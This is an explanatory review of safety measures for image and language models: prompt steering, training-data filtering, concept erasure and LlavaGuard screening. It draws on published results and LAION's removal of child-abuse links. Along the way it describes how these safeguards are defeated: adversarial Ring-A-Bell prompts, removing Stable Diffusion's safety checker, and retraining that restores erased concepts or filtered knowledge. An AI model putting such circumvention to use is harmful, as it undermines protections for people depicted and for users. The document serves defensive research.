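In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) used a concept-erasure method called DUO to suppress nudity or violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then added text-based steering. If a model can avoid only what it still connects with the words of the instruction, steering should lose its effect after erasure.

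They tested SLD at its medium setting and SAFREE, which adjusts a prompt's representation when it is too close to a list of unwanted terms. For nudity they used 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a collection designed to defeat safety measures. For violence they used the 150 I2P prompts most likely to produce flagged images. The table gives the share of images that the detectors classified as safe at four strengths of erasure.

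| Erasure | Nudity: erasure only | With SLD | With SAFREE | Violence: erasure only | With SLD | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90% | 95% | 94% | 61% | 56% | 54% |
| Strong | 93% | 94% | 84% | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate | 72% | 72% | 68% | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Weakest | 44% | 48% | 57% | 19% | 58% | 57% |

For nudity, steering added little and sometimes made results worse. At the second-strongest level of erasure, SAFREE reduced the share of safe images from 93% to 84%. For violence, steering also made results worse after the strongest erasure, but after the weakest it raised the share of safe images from 19% to 58%. The word "ineffective" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The violence results fit Brack and colleagues' argument fairly well, since steering helped most where the model had kept the most of the concept. However, a model that starts at 19%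 also has the most room to improve.

The nudity results are harder to interpret. Even after the weakest erasure, which left more than half the images unsafe, SLD improved the result by only four percentage points. SLD might have failed here even without erasure, since Choi and colleagues found that it failed to protect the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 against a similar collection of hostile prompts.

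A further experiment does point to erasure. Shin and colleagues replaced the written list of unwanted terms with a numerical representation computed from unsafe images. A program adjusted it until the erased model associated it with those images, which took about 15 minutes per model. With SLD, the share of safe images in the nudity test then rose from 48% to 94% after the weakest erasure, and from 72% to 99% after moderate erasure. The pictures also differed more from those of the original model, so some of the gain came from departing from what the user had asked for.

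The erased models had evidently kept the concept of nudity but lost much of its connection to ordinary words. Exposure to unwanted content in training therefore helps only if the model can connect what it learned to the words of the instruction meant to suppress it.

A model trained on filtered data differs from one that has been taught to ignore the word "nudity". Its encoder may represent the word as well as ever, but its image network has had fewer chances to learn what nudity looks like. The results of Shin and colleagues therefore don't show that steering would fail on such a model. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the nearest real example, SEGA worked about as well as on version 1.4.

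Steering would fail if a filtered model could still assemble an offensive picture from harmless parts but could not make a clear prediction from the text that names it. Hate and humiliation seem more likely to cause this problem than nudity, because they depend on how the parts of a scene relate to each other. The models from *No Safe Dose* would allow a direct test. Friedrich and colleagues trained them with the same design but different shares of unsafe images, and offer them to other researchers. Giving each model the same SEGA instruction would show whether those trained on more unsafe images were better at avoiding them.

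## The case for removing it from the training data or the model

Developers couldn't keep every image, whatever such an experiment showed, because some are illegal to possess. On 19 December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to images that were, or probably were, child sexual abuse material. LAION had tried to filter out such images when it built the dataset. It withdrew LAION-5B the same day and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links.

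In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) described how it cleaned the dataset. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images or their web addresses. LAION already had hashes for the images in its own dataset, so it could compare the lists without opening any images. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found.

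LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But that bound applies only to images the organisations already knew about, since an abuse image that nobody had reported would not match any hash on the lists.

The cleaned dataset also leaves out about 65 million other entries with suspicious captions and a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images. Because LAION removed so many entries at once, nobody can find the illegal links by comparing the old list with the new one. A stricter version drops 176 million entries, about 3% of the total, including most of the pornography. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough to keep abuse images out of a dataset this large, and advised other developers to use hash lists too.

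The law also covers some of what models produce. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, had begun to apply. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Brack and colleagues favour written instructions partly because standards vary between users, but that argument does not apply where the law sets the standard.

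### Skewed data

Most offensive images are legal, but a model trained on them can still learn bad associations with ordinary words. In the test with country names, the share of nude images for Japan was more than twice the average. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the test with SLD's strong setting, the share fell to 12% for Japan and 9.25% on average, so Japan's share was still about 1.3 times the average.

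The pattern between countries partly remained. The researchers found a correlation of 0.52 between the rankings of the 50 countries with and without SLD, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is unsurprising because an instruction to avoid nudity lowers the figure for every country but doesn't require the model to treat them alike.

The test may also make SLD look better than it is. The detector counted only exposed genitals, so it would have missed a sexualised picture of a woman in underwear.

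Schramowski and colleagues accept that SLD can't remove the bias by itself. Someone has to notice a bias before writing an instruction against it, so the researchers also call for reducing the bias in the dataset or, preferably, eliminating it. Deleting pornography is one way to do that, but the filter on Stable Diffusion 2.0 only weakened the bias. Adding ordinary photographs of Japanese people might also help by giving the model something else to associate with the word.

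### Models that anyone can run

A steering instruction is part of the software around a model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. The same is true of the image checker that came with Stable Diffusion. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, cite an August 2022 online tutorial on removing the checker, from the same month the model was publicly released. Because users can remove such protections, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, consider only protections built into the weights when they discuss open models.

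Many users would have reason to leave the instruction out. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Wagner and Cetinić of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a website for sharing open models and the pictures people make with them. The share flagged as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of this is probably legal adult material, but people who want to make it won't include an instruction that prevents it.

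I think this is the most serious objection to relying on inference-time instruction, and it has no good answer when someone sets out to make abusive pictures.

 

The objection matters less for users who get a disturbing picture from a harmless-looking prompt, because they have no reason to remove the instruction.

### Two tests of filtering

Filtering the training data leaves no safety instruction for users to switch off, but that helps only if the model can't produce the unwanted content anyway. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and its partner All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, because a model can combine what it has learned from separate images. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

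Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would work. They compared more than 20 automatic ways to detect children in captioned images. The best found 93.9% of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35% of those without. They applied it to two training sets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, and it removed about 27% of each. They estimated that it left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller set and 519,000 in the larger.

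Creţu and colleagues then trained image models on the filtered and unfiltered sets. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but not enough to stop a determined user. They concluded that current filters give limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to models with open weights. For open models, they found that even a perfect filter would not be enough.

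The stand-in is simpler than the material it represents, so the exact difficulty may differ. The training sets were also small by commercial standards. A filter with the same detection rate would leave many more pictures of children in a set of billions, and the researchers expect weaker protection there.

Filtering also changed some ordinary images, though overall quality scores mostly stayed the same. The model trained on the larger filtered set produced fewer recognisable playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models produced older women for the prompt "mother". A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects and introduced others. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make related subjects easier to produce, but they expect the changes in how the model depicts them to remain.

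Filtering worked better in a test with language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter, aimed at biology that might help someone develop a weapon, removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They tested the models' remaining knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless topics. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

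The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as comparison models that were given safeguards only after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps takes little computing, but they think good training text would be expensive to obtain. The filter didn't stop a model from using the information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

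The two results are less contradictory than they look. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They also tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text. A picture is also easier than a laboratory technique to piece together from related examples.

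The tests also had different standards for success. An occasional lucky answer makes little difference to a biology score, which is based on every question, but an image filter has failed if one attempt in several produces the forbidden picture.

Violence, harassment and hate are more like toxicity than like laboratory knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence for filtering dangerous facts out of a language model, but weak evidence that filtering would stop an image model from producing offensive pictures.

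### Concept erasure

Erasure changes a finished model's weights, so it doesn't need a new dataset or a separate instruction. Gandikota and colleagues start with two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other to match a target computed from the frozen copy:

new prediction for the concept = no-prompt prediction − strength × (concept prediction − no-prompt prediction)

In the earlier worked example, the no-prompt prediction for component A was 0.2, and the unwanted text raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. With a strength of 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. The edited model learns to move away from the concept when the word appears in a prompt, much like applying a steering instruction and saving the result in the weights.

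Erasure, like steering, works only if the model already represents the concept clearly. To identify what to remove, it therefore relies on the same kind of knowledge that Brack and colleagues want to keep.

Gandikota and colleagues edited the model to remove nudity, using only the word "nudity", 1,000 small training updates and images that the model generated itself. They edited the layers that don't take the prompt as direct input, because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. When they generated one image for each I2P prompt, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 with its filtered training data, and 134 from the edited model.

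The filtered model's count is about half that of version 1.4. This is a much larger drop than in the 2023 test, which suggests that the earlier figures did understate the filter's effect. Erasure still did better than filtering here.

Stronger erasure does more damage to other pictures. At a strength of 1, the method removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the images by 7%. At a strength of 10, it removed 92% but lowered accuracy by 34%.

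Zheng and colleagues developed a successor, OPSD-Erase, to fix a mismatch in earlier methods, which usually train on half-finished images that differ from those the edited model produces when it generates a picture. OPSD-Erase trains the edited model on its own half-finished images and corrects it at each step, using the original model's prediction for a harmless version of the prompt. It also trains on unrelated prompts to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

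Across all seven I2P categories, the share of unsafe images fell from 35.6% to 4.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 20.8% for SLD. On Z-Image, a newer model, the share fell from 12.2% to 4.1%, but the model's score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, dropped from 61 to 55.

Results for erasure depend heavily on the test. For sexual prompts, Zheng and colleagues report that the 2023 method reduced the share of unsafe images from 55% to 16% in one comparison, but only from 35% to 31% in another with a different protocol.

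Erased concepts can often be recovered, although Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent their method even with access to the weights. Zheng and colleagues exclude retraining from their tests because it can bring erased concepts back.

### The authors' later work

Since their 2023 paper, Brack, Friedrich, Schramowski and Kersting have worked on screening images as well as steering models. With Lukas Helff, they built LlavaGuard, a model that checks an image against a written safety policy. It rates the image as safe or unsafe, assigns a category and gives a reason (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, *LlavaGuard*, 2024). The default policy has nine categories, and users can rewrite the rules or allow a whole category. To teach the model to follow such changes, the researchers included training examples in which an altered policy permitted an image that the default policy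 would forbid.

On a test set of 824 examples, the larger version of LlavaGuard reached 90.8% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 72.9%. LlavaGuard also rated about 20,000 of the 1.3 million images in ImageNet as unsafe. Q16 had flagged more than 40,000, partly because it failed to distinguish harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

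LlavaGuard partly resolves the group's own objection that filtering locks in one definition of inappropriate content. A developer can use it to screen the same dataset under a new policy without building a new classifier, but would still need to retrain the image model.

Screening at this scale is also affordable for a large company. The smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so the 2.32 billion images behind Stable Diffusion would take about five and a half years on one processor, or two days on a thousand. But it missed 13% of the unsafe images in the test, and a similar error rate could leave millions of unsafe images in a dataset of billions.

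Helff and colleagues say that cleaning datasets can make models safer but that safeguards during deployment remain crucial. They used LlavaGuard to check 11,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had made from I2P prompts, and it rated about 20% of them unsafe.

On 1 December 2025, the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about AI-generated child abuse images. In it, Schramowski and Kersting explained how developers can train and structure a system so that it doesn't generate illegal content, and how technical safeguards can make abuse more difficult. Their research centre summarised their comments in *hessian.AI researchers featured in ARD documentary on safe AI systems*.
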